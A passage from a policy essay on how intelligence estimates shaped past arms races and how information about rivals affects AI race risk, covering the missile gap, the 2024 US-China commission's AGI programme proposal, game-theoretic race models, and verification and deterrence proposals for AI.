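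The public argument also relied on an uneven comparison. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that people compared planned US missiles with the missiles analysts thought the Soviet Union might have in future. Forecasts of what a rival could build usually exceed what it does build, because governments rarely use all their capacity. The same mistake is possible with AI chips, since the White House's forecast that Huawei could make a few million chips in 2026 was also about what a rival might manage.

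Satellite photographs ended the argument over the missile gap. In January 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, who had firmly believed in the gap, personally studied pictures from the Corona satellites. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, Soviet launchers were large enough to spot easily, but none appeared in the pictures. Official estimates took longer to change. Over the summer the satellites photographed more sites, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, reported that the ICBM programme was in difficulty. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, analysts stayed cautious in their June 1961 estimate because the new material contradicted what they expected and they were not yet sure of Penkovsky. In September analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 ICBMs, when it actually had about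 four.

If the wrong estimates had caused the American build-up, one would expect the correction to have stopped it. The sequence of events suggests otherwise:

| Date | What American officials knew or said | What the United States ordered or built |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1957 | The Soviet programme may be a crash programme | The government speeds up its own missile programmes |
| February 1961 | McNamara says there is no evidence of a large Soviet effort | In March, President Kennedy asks Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs |
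| September 1961 | The Soviet Union has no more than 25 ICBMs | Work on Minuteman continues, and the first missiles are ready in October 1962 |
| September 1967 | McNamara says that better information would have led to a smaller arsenal | The United States has 1,000 Minuteman missiles |

The Air Force deployed all 1,000 of its Minuteman missiles after a new intelligence estimate had shown that there was no missile gap. The correction affected diplomacy sooner. In October 1961, a month after the estimate, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced that the United States was well ahead.

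McNamara said in 1967 that he had known from satellites in 1961 that the Soviet Union had few missiles, but also knew that it had the industry to build many more. He had no evidence that it planned to, but thought a defence planner should prepare for it anyway. On this account, the American arsenal did grow because of poor information, but the missing information was about Soviet intentions, which no photograph could have shown. The Soviet Union later built more than 1,000 ICBMs, so McNamara's caution looks better in hindsight than the original scare does, unless the Soviet build-up was itself a response to the American one.

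Domestic politics is an alternative explanation. Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 by claiming that the Eisenhower administration had let the country fall behind. When McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, Kennedy said it was too early to judge. The journalist David Halberstam later reported that some White House advisers believed 450 or so Minuteman missiles would be enough, and that McNamara agreed but asked for 950 because it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without "getting murdered". If this is accurate, more than half of the missiles he requested had nothing to do with Soviet strength. The Air Force had wanted about 3,000, so McNamara may also have used the new estimates to resist a larger programme, and nobody can cleanly separate that effect from the effect of domestic politics.

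The CIA defended its analysts in *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, a talking paper from November 1968. It admitted that they had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects and had not found the error until 1961, but argued that their estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it. It blamed the shock of the Soviet successes of 1957 and the public comparisons of the two countries' programmes. The estimates were secret, but both defenders and critics of the administration used their conclusions in public. The CIA had an interest in sharing the blame, though the order of events supports its argument.

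The errors in the American estimates came partly from analysts' assumptions, not just from missing information. British analysts had very similar raw material but estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately. They were not more skilled in general, since they later did badly with the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles. They had started from different assumptions, which happened to be better for ICBMs.

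Weapons programmes can also outlast the fears that started them. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the missile gap helped set patterns in the arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War. Once a production line exists, its workers, the armed service that uses its product and the local members of Congress all want it to continue. To have this effect, the false estimates only had to last until the United States had made its main commitments.

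### Rivals that were further ahead than expected

Underestimating a rival can also lead governments to start programmes. American officials and scientists agreed that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before 1953, but it tested one in August 1949. Houghton, in a University of Maryland dissertation, adds that the surprise was more confusing because American intelligence had assessed Germany's atomic programme correctly in 1944. Five months after American officials learned of the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Some American scientists had wanted this weapon for years, but the test made it much harder for their opponents to argue for restraint. With a more accurate forecast, Truman might have decided more calmly, but he might still have made the same decision.

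Western intelligence failed even more badly over the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning these weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its work on them. Western agencies became suspicious, especially after anthrax killed more than 60 people near a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But they did not understand the scale of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. The laboratories looked much like civilian ones from outside, which is also true of many AI data centres.

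The American and British governments protested privately and pressed for inspections, but did not respond by building similar weapons. The United States had given them up in 1969, considered them of little military use and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. So discovering that a rival is far ahead does not always lead a government to start a matching programme. That depends on whether it thinks having the same weapon would protect it.

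Soviet scientists were afraid of an American biological weapons programme that no longer existed. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the American renunciation was a lie. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. President Yeltsin ordered an end to the Russian programme the next year, but the collapse of the Soviet Union in the meantime probably mattered far more than anything Alibek had seen.

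### A Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence?

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first of the ten main recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, which Congress created in 2000, reports every year on the security effects of trade with China, but it can only advise.

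The commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that ranks government orders. A supplier must fill a DX order before any other, so a chipmaker might have to serve the programme before its ordinary customers.

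The goal was less specific. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, and added that these would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first condition without meeting the second, so a government that paid for such a programme would not know when it had finished or when a rival had won.

All 12 commissioners approved the report after six public hearings with 59 witnesses. The unanimous vote shows broad agreement between the parties, but it covered the whole report, whose 32 recommendations ranged from import duties to biotechnology.

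The evidence in the commission's chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), does not obviously support a race. According to its key findings, the United States leads in AI models, total computing power and cloud services, and it and its allies lead in advanced chips. The findings describe China's success across the main areas of AI as "mixed" and mention numerous Chinese efforts to build advanced models, some led by the government, but no programme to build AGI.

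The chapter is more persuasive about China's ability to run such a programme. China built an atomic bomb by 1964 through a national effort known as Project 596. Later state programmes helped produce a supercomputer that was for a time the world's fastest. In 2015 the government set targets for ten industries, and the South China Morning Post claimed in 2024 that China had met 86 per cent of them. The commissioners still had to show that China wanted AGI, because these examples show only what it can do when it wants something.

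Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Critics replied that the full report of almost 800 pages mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States build it. They also found that the report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and in one place treats OpenAI as a model. These errors suggest that no AI specialist checked the draft carefully, but they are little evidence of what China is doing.

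The critics' main point has limits too. The commissioners received classified briefings and may put what they learn in a classified annex, so the public report may leave out their best evidence. Some of the critics relied on a Chinese plan from 2017, which is poor evidence of what leaders in Beijing wanted seven years later. Neither side presented much evidence, but the commissioners were proposing to spend the money, and if they had secret evidence they could at least have said so publicly.

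Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, gave a reason for the programme that did not depend on China having one. In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he said that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". If the first country to build AGI gained a decisive and lasting advantage, even a small chance of China succeeding would justify a large programme. The same reasoning kept Groves going. The argument depends on how large and lasting the advantage would be. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, partly because Soviet spies had copied the design. An AI model may be easier to steal than a bomb factory, so a crash programme with poor security could help the rival almost as much as the country that built it.

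Compton had reason in 1942 to think that Germany was level or ahead, but the commissioners in 2024 themselves found that the United States was ahead of China. The country therefore had more time to find out what China was doing before it committed itself.

In the same list, the commissioners recommended more experts and better data for BIS, and a task force to judge whether export controls were working. But they did not make the AGI programme depend on any of this information. Congress could have funded the research into China's plans first, for a tiny fraction of the programme's cost, and the commissioners did not explain why it shouldn't.

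### What does Beijing want?

RAND researchers examined Chinese AI policy in 2025 and found a different aim from the one Helberg described. Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030, adding more than $1 trillion of value to other industries such as manufacturing, health care and farming. It also wants AI for its armed forces. President Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance in chips and software when the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, met to discuss AI in April 2025. RAND expected China to remain at least a close second to the United States.

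These are public goals, and a government that had a secret programme would not list it among them. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have also said they want to build AGI. A state fund that buys chips for ordinary industrial uses would help them do it, even if its officials did not intend to. China could therefore be racing towards AGI without its government having decided to.

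China's actions are better evidence of its intentions than its statements. A government in a desperate race would probably buy every good chip it could, gather the best ones in one place and keep its results secret. Beijing has visibly done little of this. RAND criticises it for spreading chips inefficiently among companies. In 2026 Beijing left hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong to protect Huawei's market, and it has allowed its leading companies to publish their models. A secret laboratory could still exist, and Beijing could change its policy quickly, but its rationing of H200s is hard to reconcile with a crash programme.

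American assessments from November 2026 mostly describe Chinese aims that fall short of a race for AGI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, calls the publication of open-weight models a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. The chairmen compare it to the spread of Huawei's and ZTE's network equipment, which American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked well. Removing that equipment later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. If that is Beijing's strategy, it needs good, cheap models but does not need to be first.

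The committee also found that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. This finding is a weak justification for a race, because a developer that improves mainly by copying the leader can stay close behind but will find it difficult to overtake. A faster American programme would also give Chinese developers better models to copy, unless companies could prevent the copying.

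The US–China commission published a new report on 18 November. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports the commissioners' finding that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's best chips, but that the gap in computing power remained significant. One chapter of the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Military demand is a serious reason for export controls, since an army can use AI for targeting or planning long before anyone builds AGI. It is weaker evidence that Beijing shares the goal the commissioners set for Washington in 2024.

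### How do American officials justify their own programmes?

The commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project spread without Congress having to adopt its proposal. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data to build AI for research. His order described a race for global technological dominance and called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The administration had titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Hegseth's military strategy of January 2026 similarly treated moving too slowly as the greater risk. In November 2026 the House committee's first group of recommendations called for building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

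Officials justify the programmes in similar language, but the programmes are aimed at different rivals. The House committee found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight model at the price customers wanted, and anyone can check that claim against the market. Genesis is meant to speed up science, and it could be worth its cost even if China stopped developing AI. A race to AGI is the hardest to defend without evidence about China, because most of its extra benefit comes from finishing first.

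Fear of China may also have less effect on what the US government builds than on what it declines to restrain. No private company would have built an atomic bomb in 1942, but American companies are building frontier AI for profit and would continue without a federal programme, though the government can speed them up with land, power and contracts. RAND contrasts China's $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups with OpenAI's Stargate project, a private plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion.

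The argument about coming second therefore matters most when someone proposes to slow down. Qian collects six popular claims about Chinese advantages that Americans use to oppose regulation, and argues that many of them present China's ambitions as achievements. One is that China's surveillance gives it better training data. Qian replies that Chinese and American developers mostly train on the same largely Western internet, where only about 1.1 per cent of the content is in Chinese, and that China's industry for producing more specialised data is at a very early stage. Another is that China has more talent, but DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

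Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, and that they should therefore keep the lead as large as possible. Officials could in principle measure the lead to see how much slowing it allows, but a government that always wants a larger lead would be unwilling to give up any of it by slowing down.

The 2024 recommendation names no finding about China that would end the programme or make it smaller. The Genesis order calls for yearly reports, but only on the programme's own progress. The AI plan directed CAISI to assess Chinese models without specifying what the government would do differently if they turned out to be far behind. Officials may have conditions for stopping or shrinking the programme but keep them private, since a rival that knew them could try to mislead the government. If they have no such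 conditions, they will treat news that China is catching up as a reason to speed up and news that it is falling behind as a reason to protect the lead, and neither will affect whether they continue.

Conditions would be easiest to set before a programme begins. In the bomb example, stopping required stronger evidence as the remaining cost fell, and in the 1960s the production lines soon had their own supporters. Congress could fund an AGI programme in stages and require a new assessment of China's largest training runs, its use of chips and any sign of a central project before releasing the money for each stage. Any finding that China was not trying to build AGI would then reach Congress while most of the money was still unspent.

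## Can better information about a rival make a race more dangerous?

Better information about a rival can make a race more dangerous if it shows both sides that they are almost level and that a small lead will decide the winner. Each side then has a strong reason to cut safety work. But better information can also reduce the danger by showing one side that it is too far behind to catch up, or by showing each side that the other has slowed down.

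By Blackwell's theorem, free information never leaves a single decision-maker worse off on average, because the decision-maker can ignore it. The theorem assumes that the information doesn't change how anyone else behaves. In a race, each side plans for what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other knows. A government that receives a report on its rival and ignores it may still be worse off for having received it, if the rival expects the government to act on the report.

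### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. In the model, several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety work slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

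A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. When the maximum capability μ is high, the gap in capability between the teams is usually too large for either to make up by cutting safety, so they have less reason to cut it.

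With two teams, the winner's safety level depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (never above 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Neither team's capability, not even its own | μ ÷ 2e |
| Only its own capability, c | c ÷ (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities | Δ ÷ e, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability |

The last formula follows from the laggard's choice. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the laggard must accept a safety level at least Δ lower, so its expected value from winning is at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until these two values are equal, at s = Δ ÷ e. Above that level, the laggard would try to overtake.

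Suppose that the enmity is 1, the maximum capability is 2 and the leader's capability is 1.6. The probability of disaster is then:

| Laggard's capability | Neither capability known | Each team knows its own | Both capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| Average over all possible pairs of teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Sharing information removes the risk of disaster when one team is far behind, but makes disaster very likely when the teams are close. On average it does more harm than good here, lowering each team's chance of winning without a disaster from 33 to 29 per cent.

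Most of the increase in risk comes from teams learning their own capability, which a government can hardly avoid. Learning about a rival raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent, and only if both teams learn the other's capability and know that the other has learned theirs. If only one team discovers its rival's capability, and the rival doesn't suspect it, the average risk of disaster stays at 33 per cent. The informed team's chance of a safe win rises to 50 per cent and the other's falls to 17. In this example, spying shifts the advantage without adding to the danger as long as it stays secret, but a government that acts on what it has learned may reveal the spying.

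The result also depends on the teams' enmity and maximum capability. If both are 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent when neither team knows either capability, 78 per cent when each knows only its own, and 67 per cent when each knows both. So if teams know their own capability, openness is safer than secrecy. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability cuts safety in case the rival is stronger, whereas a team that knows both capabilities cuts it only if the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information is a danger, but their formulas support this only for some kinds of race.

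### What if the stronger side can lose?

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny lead is as good as a large one. Research rarely works so neatly. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but add luck. If two states have performances k₁ and k₂, after subtracting their safety work, the first wins with probability:

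1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger state wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 99 per cent if m is 50.

When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting safety, so it takes more care whatever it knows. States gain more by cutting safety when small leads decide the race, and those that know they are close gain the most. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6 and riskier after that. The earlier model is the extreme case where m is infinite.

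It is hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology improves on an existing one and researchers know which steps to take. Scaling laws make some AI progress predictable, but new algorithms are much harder to predict. A race is also less dangerous if the second country to build a system gets most of the same benefits a few months later, because neither country then has much reason to take risks to be first.

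Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider accidents caused by the loser, which can happen when states run dangerous tests before anyone has won. Each state's safety then depends partly on the other's precautions, so each takes less care itself. If enmity is at its maximum, neither state knows its own capability, and both contribute equally to safety, they may choose half the safety level they would if only the winner's precautions counted. This version seems closer to AI, since companies experiment with unreleased models long before anyone could be said to have won.

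Four historical cases illustrate the theory:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missile race: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

South Africa hid its nuclear weapons, and its neighbours did not start programmes in response. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the United States rushed to launch its own satellite and did so four months later. These cases fit the theory, but one case per cell is weak evidence, and each case has other explanations. For example, many states that joined the treaty had allies with nuclear weapons, so they had less need for their own. In the missile race, the United States wrongly believed it was behind, so the example shows the danger of a wrong estimate as much as the danger of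 secrecy.

Hostility changes how a weaker state responds to being behind. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Stafford et al. also find, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. News that a rival is far behind is therefore reassuring only when enmity is low.

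### Can rivals stop if they can see each other?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and ask whether companies might stop without such an agreement.

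In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As the leading technology advances, further development becomes more likely to cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. After stopping, a firm still earns from what it has already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they will both have stopped by the time that:

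disaster risk from developing further = proportional rise in profit from developing further

At that point, a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and, with nobody left to race, will prefer to stop too.

Suppose that each year of development raises a firm's profit by 12 per cent, whatever its rival has done, and that the yearly risk of disaster starts at zero and rises steadily by two percentage points a year. The firms stop after six years, by which time the chance that a disaster has happened is about 30 per cent. Perfect visibility prevents an endless race, but the firms still accept a risk that most other people would not, because the only loss they count from a disaster is their own profits.

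If a firm stops racing and its rival finds out late, the rival gains ground in the meantime. Both firms may keep racing until disaster strikes if the delay is long enough. If the delay is short, they always stop eventually, though each would rather stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival might never stop racing. The firms race until disaster if this suspicion is strong, while two rational firms very probably stop if it is weak. When the suspicion is moderate, faster monitoring can make the race more dangerous before it makes it safer. A firm that might have stopped at once now loses little by waiting for its rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first makes sense only when detection is faster still, because the other firm will then follow almost immediately. A government that pays for a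 modest improvement in monitoring could therefore, in theory, end up with a more dangerous race.

### How long can a company hide its progress?

Real developers can change speed or pause without stopping for ever. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can do the same, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research. Firms are "pacing" when they keep their capabilities exactly level with safety research.

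Let α be the rate at which a year of its own full-speed development raises a firm's profit, and β the rate at which a year of its rival's lowers it. If the risk of disaster is a constant λ a year whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, then:

- below (1 − g) × (α − β), firms that start level can't sustain pacing
- between that figure and (1 − g) × α, both racing and pacing can last
- above (1 − g) × α, pacing can last, and a firm would slow down even if its rival always raced.

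For example, with α = 1, β = 0.6 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.2 and 0.5. Between those limits, each firm paces because it expects its rival to race if it does. That threat works only if the rival finds out. If a new model stays hidden until its developer deploys it, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before anyone responds.

The longest delay that still allows pacing depends on the danger. If the firms in this example discount future profits at a rate of 0.8 a year and λ is 0.3, pacing can survive a delay of up to about seven and a half months. If λ is 0.25, the limit is about three and a half months. If λ is above 0.5, no delay prevents pacing, because being ahead of safety research is too dangerous to be worth it. These figures are invented, but they show why a few months of secrecy might matter. They also suggest that fast monitoring is most useful when the danger is moderate.

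*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that a hidden AI model brings neither profit nor danger until the company deploys it. But AI companies now use unreleased models in their own research, so a hidden lead could grow faster than the paper assumes, and the tolerable delay before others learn of it would probably be shorter. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the actual delay by making internal progress public, although the evaluators at OpenAI so far study only safety.

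### Why do the models give different answers?

The models disagree mainly because they are about different kinds of information:

| Model | What rivals can learn about each other | When information helps or harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability, before a single choice | Harms if the maximum capability is high; can help if both it and enmity are low |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same, but luck also affects who wins | Harms only if small leads usually decide the race |
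| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the other has stopped | Helps if it arrives quickly; at moderate trust, a partial improvement can harm |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | How far the other has advanced, perhaps after a delay | Helps if the danger is moderate and the delay is short |

In the first two, a state learns how strong its rival is and then makes one choice, so it never sees any restraint it could reward. In the other two, each side sees what the other does and can respond, so information lets them cooperate. A government could use this difference when deciding what to disclose. Proof that it has stopped a large training run gives a rival a reason to stop too, while a chart showing that the two countries' best models are nearly equal may give the rival a reason to hurry.

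All four models assume the players know how dangerous the technology is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They find that certainty about the technology encourages racing.

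A simplified version shows why. Winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −C. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If racing against a paused rival guarantees victory except for a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, it is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × C, so a selfish state prefers to race unless C is at least 2.3. If racing raises the chance of winning only to 70 per cent, the state should pause once C exceeds about 0.9. Convincing evidence that superintelligence is within reach could therefore tempt a state to race even if it learned nothing new about its rival. Convincing evidence of the danger would raise C and make racing less attractive.

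Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more realistic because leaders and the public are increasingly worried about losing control of AI. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on expert surveys, and their model uses the same figure for every state that races.

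Openness may also make companies more willing to share the rewards of winning. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the 2013 model under which the winner gives away part of any enormous profit. The pledge reduces the effective enmity because losing is less bad. If firms pledge half the prize to causes they consider 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. A leader with an advantage of 0.5 then chooses a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Bova and colleagues find that firms often accept a wider range of pledges when they know each other's capabilities. Knowing that the race is close makes it more dangerous, so the firms have more to gain from an agreement.

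### Does falling behind make people take risks?

The players in those models calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how real people behave. The experiment paired people recruited online as rival companies, and 340 of the 471 recruits finished. Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a rival who chose Safe, it earned 2.4 points rather than 1, and against a rival who chose Unsafe, 2 rather than 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points.

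The winner could still lose everything in a "setback". The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely in the 90 per cent group than in the 60 per cent group, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The two groups differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and their paper is inconsistent about whether its members took more or fewer risks than the others.

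The effect in the title comes from an unplanned analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 27 or 34 per cent, depending on whether the calculation allowed for the player's first move. Only the larger estimate was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.048). When players had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again. The summary "Falling behind drives unsafe development" therefore overstates the results.

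The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. Players whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of choosing it themselves. But even this increase fell to 33 per cent, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in the type of analysis the researchers had planned, which allows for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout.

The experiment can't show whether secrecy would have made the race safer, because all the players could see their rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk. It is also a poor guide to how states behave. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risks, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Two players who always chose Unsafe also earned more per round than two who always chose Safe. Governments have advisers and far more time to think than people playing an online game. The tendency to copy a rival seems more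 likely to apply to governments than the effect of falling behind, though officials may copy for different reasons.

### What can inspectors see without learning too much?

To copy a rival's restraint, a government needs proof of it, and providing that proof can be dangerous. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise. But the same access may help the inspecting state to attack, or to copy what it finds. An agreement is possible only if:

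access needed to detect cheating ≤ access that the inspected state can safely allow

If no level of access meets this condition, two states may keep arming even though both would be better off with a treaty. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

For AI, the access that proves most also exposes most:

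| What inspectors examine | What it can show | What it may expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power use and number of chips | The largest training run the site could do | The location and size of a target |
| Traffic between chips | Whether many chips are working on one training run | How the developer organises its work |
| A model's answers to agreed tests | Whether it exceeds a limit on capability | Its strengths and weaknesses |
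| A model's weights and training records | How the developer made it | Enough to copy it |

Satellites already reveal much of what is in the first row, so a state gives up little by confirming it. Disclosing what is in the last row reveals much more sensitive information. A company that lets foreign inspectors copy its weights loses its lead, and a government may lose a military secret. Customers also run private work in the same data centres, so an inspector who reads everything the chips are doing would see that work too.

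Technical proposals are meant to let inspectors check a developer's claims without seeing the evidence behind them. During training, a developer could regularly record a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if the weights do but doesn't reveal them. Inspectors could later choose some stages of the training at random and have a sealed computer repeat them, reporting only whether the results matched the fingerprints. If the developer had falsified 1 per cent of the stages, repeating 300 of them would expose at least one false stage about 95 per cent of the time. The method can't detect training on machines the developer never declared.

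Another proposal is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. The chips could still run finished models for customers but would struggle to train a large one together. For capability tests, a sealed computer could hold both the model and the questions and report only "pass" or "fail". A rival would then learn that the model was below the limit but not how far below, which is an advantage in the race models. If both countries' models were just under the limit, though, each country might guess that the other's was too, and the race would be close again.

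Both sides would have to trust the sealed computer. The Chinese government has objected to American chips because they might contain hidden functions, and American officials would be unlikely to accept a Chinese device in their data centres. Engineers from both countries could build a batch together, take apart a random sample and install the rest. This would make tampering harder, but it would take time, and neither side could start a verified slowdown until the devices existed.

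### What do agreements and deterrence need to know?

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 people who work at frontier AI companies, addresses this delay. According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the signatories want the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would need. This is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown, and it is sensible because governments could prepare the tools while they still disagree about whether to use them. The signatories' support is also evidence that people close to the work consider pacing desirable, though it can't show that a rival country would accept it.

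The side that is behind in a race may want something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which that side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Both sides keep to the pact because they gain from it. When the rewards for being first are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is, so the two sides would first need to measure the gap.

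The United States and China have started with a much smaller step. Axios reported that after a summit between their presidents in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI. If an AI agent from one country broke into another country's systems, a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating an accident as an attack. But an incident channel doesn't let either government check what the other is training. It also involves the same trade-off as inspections, because a full account of what an escaped agent did would reveal the agent's capabilities.

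Deterrence might restrain a rival without its consent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from racing for dominance in AI. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Fudenberg and Koh cite the idea as a way for the United States and China to sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres.

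The threat works only if each side can see a dangerous project in time, knows where it is, and can damage it. A state could weaken all three conditions by putting data centres underground or dividing a training run between several sites. If it has already finished the model, destroying the data centre may achieve little, since copies can run on far fewer chips. A state that opened its data centres to inspectors would also give its rival a list of targets. Deterrence depends partly on that vulnerability, but few governments would choose it.

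The two sides would also have to agree on what justifies an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They warn that two states could reach different conclusions about the balance of power and go to war because each expected to win. A state could also be quick to attack in a crisis if it feared, even wrongly, that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. In both cases, secrecy is itself dangerous, and better information about capabilities might prevent a war even if it made the race closer.

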